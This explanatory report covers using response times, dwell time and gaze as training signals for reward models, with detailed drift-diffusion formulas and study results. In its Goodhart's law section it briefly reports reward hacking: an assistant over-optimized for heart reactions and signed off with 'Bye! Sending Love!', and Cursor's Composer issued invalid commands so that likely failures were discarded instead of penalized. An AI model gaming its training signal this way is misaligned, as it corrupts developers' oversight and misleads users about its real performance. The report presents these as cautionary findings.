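# Hesitation, dwell time and gaze as training signals and their dangers

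## What are implicit signals, and why train AI systems on them?

An implicit signal is behaviour that a computer system records while a person is doing something else, and that its developers treat as evidence of what the person wants. A shopper who wavers between two jackets before buying one has rated neither, but the wavering suggests that both appealed about equally. Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Search engines and recommender systems (software that selects which videos, posts or products to show) have used implicit signals such as clicks for more than twenty years. Since 2024, researchers have begun to train other AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, on subtler signals: how long people hesitate over a choice, how long they dwell on an item, and where they look.

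Developers usually train language models on human preferences using explicit feedback. Most of the interest in other signals comes from the gaps in that feedback.

### Training on comparisons

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer to every question a user might ask, but people can pick the better of two answers, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. The reward model is usually also a language model, modified to output a single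 number for the whole answer.

The Bradley-Terry model links those scores to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged.

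In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the original model (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, 2026).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It needs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. DPO replaces the score of an answer y in the Bradley-Terry formula with β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant that the developers choose. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. *DRIFT* (Wang,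 Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as more stable and cheaper to run than RLHF, with comparable results.

### Direction without strength

Both methods start from a record of which answer a person preferred, but the record doesn't include preference strength, meaning how much more the person valued that answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses an apple over an orange and a banana over grapes. An observer can't tell from these choices which preference is stronger.

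This hardly matters with fruit, but it matters a great deal when one of the options carries a risk. Suppose one treatment cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth, while a safer one leaves every patient alive with lasting symptoms. Everybody prefers a cure to living with symptoms, and living with symptoms to death. If death is worth 0 and a cure is worth 100, the risky treatment is worth 90 on average. A patient who values life with the symptoms at 95 should take the safe treatment, and one who values it at 60 should take the risky one. Yet both patients would give identical answers if asked to compare the outcomes two at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem for an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre.

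They also expect preference strength to help a reward model generalize. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer without asking that they prefer B to C.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two reasons to doubt that the Bradley-Terry formula captures how strongly people prefer one answer to another, even though a bigger gap in scores means a more lopsided vote. First, nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone would prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two votes look alike although the stakes differ. Second, most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no vote to count. They also prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

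Their own remedy was to ask five labellers to state, for each of more than 25,000 pairs, how much they would pay to get the better answer. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice, and a model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The labellers did not actually pay, so these are stated values. Still, anyone who proposes to infer the strength of a preference from response time has to explain why a direct question would not be enough.

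The theoretical case for training on preference strength is solid, but it is less clear how much it adds in a large training run. Annotators often grade their choices on a scale from slightly better to much better, and Lambert reports that developers usually discard these grades before training. Meta used them for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after its team saw diminishing gains.

### Why developers look beyond explicit feedback

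One reason to train on implicit signals is that explicit human preferences are expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. An AI model can judge a comparison for less than a cent. Lambert finds these AI judgements consistent but prone to systematic bias, and reports that companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

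A company with millions of users can ask them for that data for free, but few of them press the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on a large Chinese assistant's dislike button in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%, among users who had volunteered to share their logs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from an assistant at Meta receive a heart reaction. Written comments are somewhat more common. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which 3.89% contained feedback, much of it as terse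 as "wrong". Many papers repeat an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback, but this is a share of users rather than messages, and the direct counts are a safer guide.

Nam and colleagues think users who don't give feedback lack the motivation to interrupt their work. Asking for ratings more often may lower satisfaction, according to earlier work cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The people who do respond are also an unrepresentative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users may rate mainly the conversations that went very well or very badly.

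Implicit signals require no effort from the user, and some companies already train on them. The software company Cursor collects reactions to its coding model Composer, including whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can deploy a retrained model every five hours. In a live comparison, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

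People often take no action of this kind, even when they like an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) treats a copied answer as the product of two conditions: the user liked the answer, and the user was inclined to copy it. People paste facts into their notes, but they rarely copy a friendly reply, even one they enjoyed. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore train the model away from good conversation. The group's method estimates the two conditions separately, but they tested it on existing rated datasets with simulated reactions, so its value on real logs is still unknown.

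Timing and gaze largely avoid this problem. Every choice has a response time, measured from when the options appear to when the person answers, and every item a person opens has a dwell time. Where a camera or eye tracker is running, reading also produces a series of fixations, the short pauses of the eye on one spot, without the user having to click anything.

### From deliberate to involuntary

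These kinds of evidence differ in how deliberately people give them. A written rating or correction is the most deliberate, because someone has to form a judgement and put it into words. Choosing between two answers takes less work. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes even less, and Hong and colleagues describe the dislike click as an immediate reaction that users do not stop to think about. Researchers disagree on where explicit feedback ends. Han and colleagues, for example, call a heart reaction implicit, although the user must hold a finger on the message and select the heart.

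Copying an answer, clicking a link or rephrasing a question is also deliberate, but users do these things for their own ends and may not know that anyone treats them as judgments. Dwell time is less deliberate, since people can leave a page whenever they like but few of them track the seconds. Hesitation is harder to control, because people can always wait longer before answering but cannot decide to find a hard choice easy. Gaze is among the least controllable of these signals. Readers can look away from a picture on purpose, but most fixations last a fraction of a second and happen without any decision. A signal is involuntary if the person cannot fully suppress or choose it, so signals can be involuntary to different degrees.

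### The opposite meanings of time

A long response time usually suggests a weak preference, whereas a long dwell time usually suggests the opposite. Someone who takes twelve seconds to pick between two films probably finds them about equally attractive, while someone who picks in one second probably has a clear favourite. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. Kaufmann and colleagues rely on the same pattern, but caution that some annotators are faster than others and some tasks take longer.

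Spending a long time with an item is usually taken as a sign of strong preference. Platforms rank videos and articles on that assumption, and Chang and colleagues found that people tend to spend longer on the chatbot answer they like.

The two readings can conflict within a single task. An annotator might take forty seconds to choose between two answers shown side by side, and spend thirty of them looking at the one on the left. The total time suggests that the choice was close, while the way it was divided suggests that the annotator liked the left-hand answer. A developer who logs only the total cannot separate reading from deciding, so choices involving long answers will look difficult.

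Context can also reverse the meaning of a duration. When someone chooses between two options, a fast response indicates a firm preference. But Hong and colleagues flag a reply as a sign of dissatisfaction if it arrives within thirty seconds and too soon for the user to have read the answer properly. Long conversations can also indicate a problem. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about ten turns, against six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, because the assistant had not yet solved the user's problem. Interpreting a duration therefore requires knowing what event started the timing and what the person was trying to do.

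### Goodhart's law

Even if a signal is interpreted correctly at first, that interpretation may stop being correct once a system is trained on the signal. According to Goodhart's law, when people optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, the proxy tends to stop tracking that quantity. For example, a school can raise exam marks by drilling its pupils on past papers for months without improving their understanding of the subject.

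Lambert applies the worry to implicit data, warning against using proxies such as page view time without asking how the measurement will behave once a model trains on it. Han and colleagues saw the effect with heart reactions. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and gave its score a small weight in training, which raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A heavier weight raised it by 28% but lowered measured helpfulness more. With too much optimization for hearts, the language model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

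Cursor's engineers ran into a version of this problem when training Composer. Their training process discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than on a benchmark, because people with work to finish notice when something is wrong. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't. It is a weaker safeguard when the signal is time spent, because users who stay longer than they meant to may never complain.

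## How does the drift-diffusion model turn decision time into preference strength?

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model (DDM) gives developers who want to train on decision times a rule for converting those times into preference strength. It assumes that a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence about which is better and answers once the evidence favors one option strongly enough. Because this process determines both the choice and its timing, an observer who records both can infer how strong the preference is.

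### From noisy evidence to a choice

Suppose someone is choosing between two films, A and B. The model keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. After t units of time the total is

E(t) = v·t + W(t)

The drift, v, is the difference in value between the films, positive if the person values A more and negative if they value B more. W(t) is noise, a random walk in very small steps that averages zero and has variance t. It represents whatever makes an impression waver from moment to moment, such as a scene that comes to mind. The person picks A if the total reaches the boundary at +b first, and B if it reaches the one at −b first. The decision time is how long the total takes to reach either boundary.

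A large drift carries the total to a boundary quickly and nearly always to the correct one. When the drift is close to zero, the total moves mostly because of noise, so it takes longer to reach a boundary and the two choices are about equally likely.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the underlying method in the 1940s to decide when to stop collecting data. Psychologists turned it into random-walk models of decisions, and Roger Ratcliff proposed the continuous version in 1978, according to Wang and Zaman (2016), *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*. Early applications dealt with perception, where one answer is correct. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues applied models of this kind to economic choices in the 1980s, according to Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), *Revealed strength of preference*, and researchers have since used them to study choices about food,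 gambles and gifts of money. In one later version, the drift depends on where the person is looking.

### The formulas

At any given time, the total is e^(2bv) times as likely to stand at +b as at −b. The time cancels out of this ratio, and Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show that the odds stay the same if the total has not touched a boundary before. The probability of choosing A is therefore

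P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

The mean decision time is

mean time = (b/v)·tanh(bv)

or b² when v is zero. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(bv) equals P(A) − P(B). It is also the mean signed choice, which is the average result if every choice of A counts as +1 and every choice of B as −1.

Dividing one average by the other gives the preference strength. When the person stops, the total is either +b or −b, so its average at that moment is b times the mean signed choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the same quantity must equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. Setting the two equal gives

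mean signed choice / mean time = v/b

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this identity to train reward models. If everyone has the same boundary b, v/b ranks preferences exactly as v does. The formula uses only the time spent deciding, so a developer must first subtract the non-decision time spent reading and pressing the key.

The table gives the results for b = 1, with times in the model's own units.

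| Drift v | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.245 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.762 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.964 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.25 |

Choices distinguish weak preferences much better than strong ones. The chance of picking the better option rises from 62% to 88% between v = 0.25 and v = 1, but by only about 0.2 percentage points between v = 3 and v = 4. Over a hundred choices, a person with v = 3 would pick the better option every time with probability 78%, and a person with v = 4 with probability 97%, so their records would usually look identical. Their mean decision times would still differ by a quarter, at 0.33 and 0.25. Individual times vary a good deal, but an average over a hundred of them is typically off by about 0.02 or less, which is accurate enough to tell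 the two people apart. For reward models that add up weighted features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, and that adding decision times slows this growth sharply.

Without the decision times, the DDM reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The formula for P(A) is the one that standard reward models already use, with the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B), equal to 2bv. The DDM adds a second equation for how long the choice takes.

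The simple division works only if the averages come from people with the same preference. Suppose one annotator strongly prefers A (v = 4), two others mildly prefer B (v = −1), and all three have b = 1. The average drift is +0.67, so A is worth more to the group. Yet A would get only 41% of the votes, and dividing the group's mean signed choice by its mean time gives about −0.3, which also favours B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoid this error by weighting each choice according to its own time before averaging. They prove that, when everyone shares a known boundary, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average drift, even if each person makes only one choice.

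### Why people might stop at a boundary

Fudenberg and colleagues derive the boundary from the cost of thinking. In their model, a person is unsure what each option is worth, learns a little more at every moment, and incurs a constant cost per unit of time. More evidence is useful only if it might change the choice. Once one option is far enough ahead, a change is so unlikely that the expected benefit of thinking longer is less than the cost, and the person should stop.

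The best boundary depends on what the person knew at the outset. If they know how much better one option is but not which one it is, the best boundary is constant. When the total is still near zero after a long time, they attribute it to noise, because they are sure that the options differ, and carry on as if they had just started. Someone who does not know the size of the difference will take the same total as a sign that the options are about equally good, so their best boundary shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t.

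This is awkward for the formulas above, which assume a constant boundary. A constant boundary is optimal for someone who already knows how much better the better option is, which is the quantity the observer is trying to infer. Most people choosing between two films or two chatbot answers don't know this in advance. The constant boundary is best seen as an approximation, used because a shrinking boundary has no simple formulas for choice probability and mean time.

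Experiments also give some support to a shrinking boundary. People's slower choices are less likely to match the ratings they gave the items beforehand. A constant boundary predicts no such decline for a given pair, because the odds of a correct choice are e^(2bv) however long the choice takes. If b shrinks while the person thinks, the odds fall with it. A constant boundary can also produce the decline when a dataset mixes easy and hard pairs, because the slow choices then come mostly from the hard ones, so the decline alone is not decisive. But when Fudenberg and colleagues fitted individual subjects, a boundary close to the optimal one described more of them than a constant boundary did.

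Optimality by itself does little to confirm the model, because the same paper proves that any boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs if the cost of thinking can change over time in any way. The theory is more useful as a reason for developers to be careful about putting times from different kinds of decision on a single scale. It predicts that people will take longer to choose between two houses than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because they start out less certain about what a house is worth.

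### Evidence from people

Wang and Zaman asked 42 students and 164 online workers to pick favourites from pairs of famous people, places and films. The students tended to choose faster when more of them preferred the same option. They took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and 89% of the choices went to Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and their choices split 59 to 41. The relationship was weaker among the online workers, who answered faster and more randomly.

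Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether decision times could rank people who had all made the same choice. In one experiment, 61 people were first asked whether they would accept a coin flip that would either win them $12 or lose them $7.50. If they refused, they got nothing. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains should be indifferent, since 1.6 × 7.50 = 12. Forty-four people refused, which on its own showed only that they probably weigh losses more than 1.6 times as heavily as gains. Under the DDM, the most loss-averse of them should have refused fastest. Ranking the 44 by their speed on this one question gave a correlation of 0.43 with a ranking based on all 30 of their choices. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted (0.41), but with so few people it could be due to chance.

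The pair then analysed three other datasets, on bets, on money now or later, and on sharing money with a stranger. From each they took the 4 to 10 extreme questions on which most people agreed, and kept only the people who had given the popular answer, so choices on those questions could not be used to tell these people apart. Their median decision times still correlated with preferences estimated from the whole dataset, at 0.50 for loss aversion and 0.59 for impatience. For sharing, the correlations were 0.50 for dislike of having less than the other person and 0.84 for dislike of having more. Each group contained only 19 to 26 people, so the exact values are uncertain.

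Konovalov and Krajbich also tried to recover preferences from decision times without using the choices. A single time shows how close someone is to indifference but not which option they prefer, though a second question can reveal this. Suppose a person takes five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and six seconds when the later payment rises to $50. Raising the later payment made the decision harder, so the person probably preferred the $25 today. When the researchers fitted the DDM to times alone, with one boundary for everybody, the resulting preferences had correlations of 0.36 to 0.57 with those estimated from choices.

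A cruder method beat this version of the DDM on all four measures, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.71. It took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, calculated the preference that would make someone indifferent in each, and averaged the results. The method uses only slow decisions because noise can produce a quick decision at any preference strength, but very slow ones happen almost only near indifference. Slow choices were also less stable. When people saw the same bets again, the choices they reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for those they repeated.

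Most of these decisions took one to three seconds, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not carry over to slower, more complex decisions. Comparing two long chatbot answers is a slower, more complex decision.

Decision times can also improve predictions of new choices. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the DDM, fitted to choices and times, with a logistic model fitted to choices alone. The DDM predicted new choices better in both of his experiments, and it also predicted how long they would take. Without times, the DDM is a logistic model, so the advantage must come from the times and from how the DDM relates them to value. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* describes a similar advantage in a series of consumer choice experiments. The advantage was larger when the model predicted the choices of new consumers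 than when it predicted further choices by the same consumers.

People can infer one another's preferences from decision times, although not very efficiently. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people dividing points between themselves and someone else, then asked 46 observers to estimate how generous each person was after watching 12 decisions. Observers who saw only the options and the time taken gave estimates that correlated with the true preferences at 0.41. The correlation was 0.84 for those who saw only the choices. Seeing the times as well did not improve it, perhaps partly because twelve different choices already reveal a person's generosity quite well. But the observers also missed information in the times. A DDM fitted to the times alone, using each person's complete set of decisions, gave estimates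 that correlated at 0.83 with those based on choices.

The link between stronger preferences and faster choices varied considerably across the 14 public datasets that Hellmann and Pachur assembled in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*. The datasets covered 1,388 participants and almost 200,000 choices between gambles, the kind of task in which Konovalov and Krajbich had found the link. A developer should check for it in new data before relying on the formulas.

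### What times reveal without the full model

Some conclusions hold even if the DDM is wrong. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) replaces the model with a much weaker assumption, that a person chooses faster the further apart two options seem at that moment. Those impressions can vary from one moment to the next in any way.

With so little assumed, choices alone can mislead an observer even about which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone whose appetite for risk varies and who repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the sure payment 60% of the time but values the lottery slightly more on average, because they prefer the sure payment by a small margin when cautious and may prefer the lottery by a large margin when bold.

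Times can reveal the problem. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, let F_x(t) be the fraction of those choices made by time t, and let F_y(t) be the same fraction for option y. If

p·F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_y(t) for every t

then the person values x at least as much as y on average. In other words, whenever an observer stops the clock, x must have received at least as many choices as y so far. The lottery example fails this test in both directions. The fastest choices all go to the lottery, because only the lottery ever wins by a large margin, and the sure payment overtakes it later. The observer then draws no conclusion, which is better than drawing the wrong one. The caution costs nothing if the DDM is true after all, because data from a DDM always pass the test in favour of the better option, whether the boundary is constant or shrinking.

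This theorem concerns the direction of a preference. To compare strengths, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that the variation is symmetric around its average. When a person chooses an option with frequency p, and p is more than half, they look at the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of those choices have been made. If the person chooses the option 80% of the time, this is the time by which a quarter of those choices have been made. A shorter time means a stronger preference. Suppose a person prefers z to both x and y, and this time is longer for z against x than for z against y. Then the preference for z over x is weaker, so the person must prefer x to y, even if nobody has asked them to compare the two. Mean or median times do not support this inference, because the right percentile depends on p. If the variation also has the same shape for every pair, the observer can calculate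 the exact probability that the person would choose x over y.

The DDM puts a number on preference strength, whereas the symmetry assumption alone only lets an observer rank preferences by strength. The method also needs the whole distribution of response times for each pair, so it requires many answers to the same question, and most preference datasets for language models contain only one per question. Answers from many people can replace repeated answers from one person if differences in how fast people respond are unrelated to what they prefer, but the result then describes the group's average valuation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues expect that applying the method outside the laboratory will also require separating the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading.

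## How well do decision times improve learned reward functions?

If decision times reveal preference strength, a reward model that learns from them should be more accurate than one that learns from choices alone. Since 2024, three research groups have developed preference-learning methods that use the drift-diffusion model (DDM), and in simulations all three beat choice-only learning, sometimes by a wide margin. There is much less evidence from real decision times, and none of the groups tested its method on people's judgements of language-model answers.

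### Finding a favourite in limited time

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that has a fixed amount of time to find a person's favourite option. The system shows the person pairs of options, records each choice and how long it took, and finally recommends one option. Slow answers leave time for fewer questions.

The method assumes that the person follows the DDM with a constant boundary and a constant, known non-decision time, and that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. A snack's features might be its sweetness, saltiness and price, and the weights describe how much this person cares about each. For every pair of options, the system divides the average signed choice by the average decision time, then uses ordinary linear regression to find the weights that best fit these ratios. The unknown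 boundary doesn't affect which option ranks highest.

Decision times help most on easy questions, where choices hardly vary. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip most recommended products, but take less time to skip the ones they strongly dislike than the ones they find slightly unappealing.

The size of this advantage follows from the variances of the two kinds of estimate. The table shows how much information each answer provides about the drift when the system asks about a single pair many times and the boundary is 1. Doubling the information per answer halves the number of answers needed for a given precision.

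| Drift | Information from the choice alone | Information from choice and time | Choice-only answers equal to one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.25 | 186 |

Decision times add almost nothing on hard questions, where the person is close to indifferent between the options. A system that sees only choices could therefore concentrate on these questions, but they take longest to answer, and the system doesn't know in advance which ones they are. Li and colleagues tried this strategy, and it did worse than choosing questions without regard to difficulty.

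The test used three laboratory datasets. In one, 42 people chose between two gambles, each offering an even chance of one of two foods. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of several snacks to a fixed reference snack, and in the last, 39 people chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted the DDM to each person's choices and times, then used the fitted model to simulate that person's answers to the system's questions. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used decision times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. Leaving the non-decision time in the recorded times made little difference.

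The datasets involved real people, but the system learned from answers simulated with the DDM, the same model the method assumes, using parameters typical of real people. The test therefore could not show what happens when people's behavior departs from the DDM. Li and colleagues warn that decision times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where attention varies.

### Learning from one answer per pair

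Averaging choices and times for each pair requires several answers to the same question, which preference datasets for language models rarely contain. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the average decision time from the pair's content. Their reward function can be a neural network rather than a weighted sum, but they assume it is the same for everyone, apart from differences that the input features describe.

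The timing model will make mistakes, and the simplest way of using it passes them straight to the reward. That approach looks for the reward difference r that brings r·t as close as possible to the choice Y, where t is the predicted time and Y is +1 or −1. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the reward difference comes out about 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction, so that training minimizes the average of

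(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

Here T is the time the person took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, which can come from choices alone. If the timing model predicts times that are too long, T − t is negative on average, and the correction offsets most of the error. The remaining error in r is the error in t times the error in r₀, divided by t.

Suppose the true reward difference is 2 and the boundary is 1, which makes the average decision time 0.48. The timing model predicts 0.53 and the first estimate of the reward difference is 1.8, so both are about 10% off. The final estimate of the reward difference is 1.82 without the correction and 1.98 with it. Statisticians call a loss Neyman-orthogonal when small errors in preliminary estimates like these have little effect on the final one.

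The correction depends on T being right. Sawarni and colleagues' claim that the loss is similarly insensitive to a mistake in the assumed non-decision time is doubtful, because such a mistake lengthens both the recorded times and the timing model's predictions, which are learned from them. The mistake therefore cancels out of T − t and is not corrected. In the example, 0.1 units of leftover reading time would reduce the estimate from 2 to about 1.66.

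For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the team proves that the error of choice-only estimates grows exponentially, and that adding decision times makes this growth polynomial. In the table above, the variance of the choice-only estimate rises more than fiftyfold as the drift goes from 2 to 4, while the variance of the estimate that also uses times roughly doubles.

All the experiments used simulated answers. In one set, random neural networks served as the true reward functions and each model learned from 2,000 pairs. With a boundary of 0.5, the mean squared error was 13.1 for choices alone, 10.3 for the uncorrected use of times and 9.3 for the corrected loss. With a boundary of 2.5, which represents more cautious people, the errors were 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1. Learning from choices alone gets worse at the higher boundary because more cautious people answer more consistently, which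 makes their choices less informative.

The gain was smaller when the researchers measured regret, the reward lost when a model picks the worse option of a pair. With a boundary of 2.5, regret fell from 0.38 for choices alone to 0.32 with uncorrected times and 0.31 with the corrected loss. A developer who only needs to know which option is better would get most of the benefit from the simpler, uncorrected method. The correction is more useful when the developer also needs to know the size of the reward.

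The team also used prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about half a million images that AI models generated from text prompts. They simulated both the choices and the decision times, treating the scores of an existing model, PickScore, as the true rewards. The corrected loss again gave the lowest error and regret. Sawarni and colleagues sketch a version of direct preference optimization that would train a language model on choices first and then on choices and times together, but they leave it for future work.

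### Pooling people with different preferences

A single reward function poorly describes a group whose members want different things. Suppose half of a group strongly prefers answer A (a drift of 4), half mildly prefers answer B (a drift of −1), and everyone has a boundary of 1. The average drift is 1.5, and A gets 56% of the votes. A would also get 56% in a group where everyone is nearly indifferent, with a drift of 0.12. The average preference for A is more than twelve times as strong in the first group, but no number of votes can reveal this difference. Decision times can distinguish the groups, because the first takes 0.51 units on average and the second takes about 1.

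A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes has the same flaw. It favours options that win often over options that people value highly on average. Echenique and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the best option for a group is worth several times as much as the one a developer would pick from choice data alone, however much of it the developer collects.

Their own method, which weights each choice by its decision time before averaging, lets annotators have different drifts but assumes that they share one boundary. For fast answers the weight is approximately

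w(t) ≈ b/t − 1/b

The first term is a speed, since the evidence covered a distance b in time t. The second accounts for noise speeding up fast decisions. The exact formula is an infinite series that falls towards zero for slow answers. With a boundary of 1, answers after 0.1, 0.5 and 2 units of time have weights of 9, 1 and 0.004.

In the DDM, the odds of a choice don't depend on how long it took, so Echenique and colleagues can solve for the weight that makes a person's weighted choices average exactly their drift. They prove that only one smooth weighting function does this. In the first group above, the strong supporters of A contribute 4 on average and the others −1, which gives the correct average of 1.5. When there are many options, a linear regression of the weighted choices on the options' features estimates the group's average weight on each feature.

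The weights depend on the boundary, which the developer doesn't know. The method estimates it from the fastest answers, by averaging e^(−λt) over all the recorded times with a large value of λ. Slow answers contribute almost nothing to this average, so it measures how common very fast ones are. The drift has little time to influence a very fast decision, so their frequency depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. As λ grows,

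−log(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

approaches b. A refined version compares the averages at λ and 4λ, which removes most of the error that remains at moderate values of λ.

Any reading time left in the data ruins this estimate, because it removes the very fast answers and makes the boundary seem farther and farther away as λ grows. Echenique and colleagues also give a version that estimates a constant delay and subtracts it. For chatbot answers, whose reading time grows with their length, they suggest adding a feature to the drift instead. This is not an obvious fix, because changing the drift also changes which answer is likely to be chosen, whereas a reading delay changes only the response time.

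The shared boundary is a more serious limitation. If people's boundaries differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the group, so more cautious people count for far too little. For example, if the estimate is 1 but an annotator has a boundary of 2 and a drift of 1, their weighted choices will average only about 0.14. Differences of this size are realistic. When Li and colleagues fitted the DDM to the 42 people choosing between food gambles, the boundaries ranged from 0.72 to 2.47.

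One of the method's main attractions is that it works even if each annotator answers only once and anonymously. Echenique and colleagues write that response times therefore require "zero user tracking or identification". This assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If caution varies, they propose estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people using the same interface or doing the same kind of task. If it also varies within those groups, a developer would need several answers that could be linked to the same person.

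In simulations with a shared boundary, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped falling after a certain amount of data, while the error of the timed estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues then tested the method on real decision times from an experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one a day to a year later. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and treated the average of the results as the correct answer. They then tried to recover this average from the pooled data, without using information about who made each choice.

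With 5,000 pooled choices, the timed estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportions. The timed estimate was off by about 3.6 degrees and the choice-only estimate by about 6.5. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but pooling had caused little error to correct. The task also had only two features, the difference in payment and the delay, so it was much simpler than comparing two pages of text.

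A reward model could also adapt to each new person instead of averaging across people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from their past choices without retraining. They prove that its predictions can remain biased however many choices it is given, and that adding response times fixes this. They report substantial improvements on simulated data and on real human decisions. However, the proof is for a transformer with a single, very simple layer. Ordinary logistic regression can recover one person's weights from enough varied choices, so the bias comes from the network's design rather than from a lack of information in the choices.

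### Judgements of language-model answers

All of these methods treat the decision as a DDM with a constant boundary, and most of the evidence for them comes from answers that researchers simulated with the same model. The real answers and times came from people making simple choices, such as whether to wait for a larger payment. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model on language data, but they inferred preference strength from agreement between annotators rather than from response times.

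One reason for the gap is that the standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, as Echenique and colleagues note. Recording them would take little effort.

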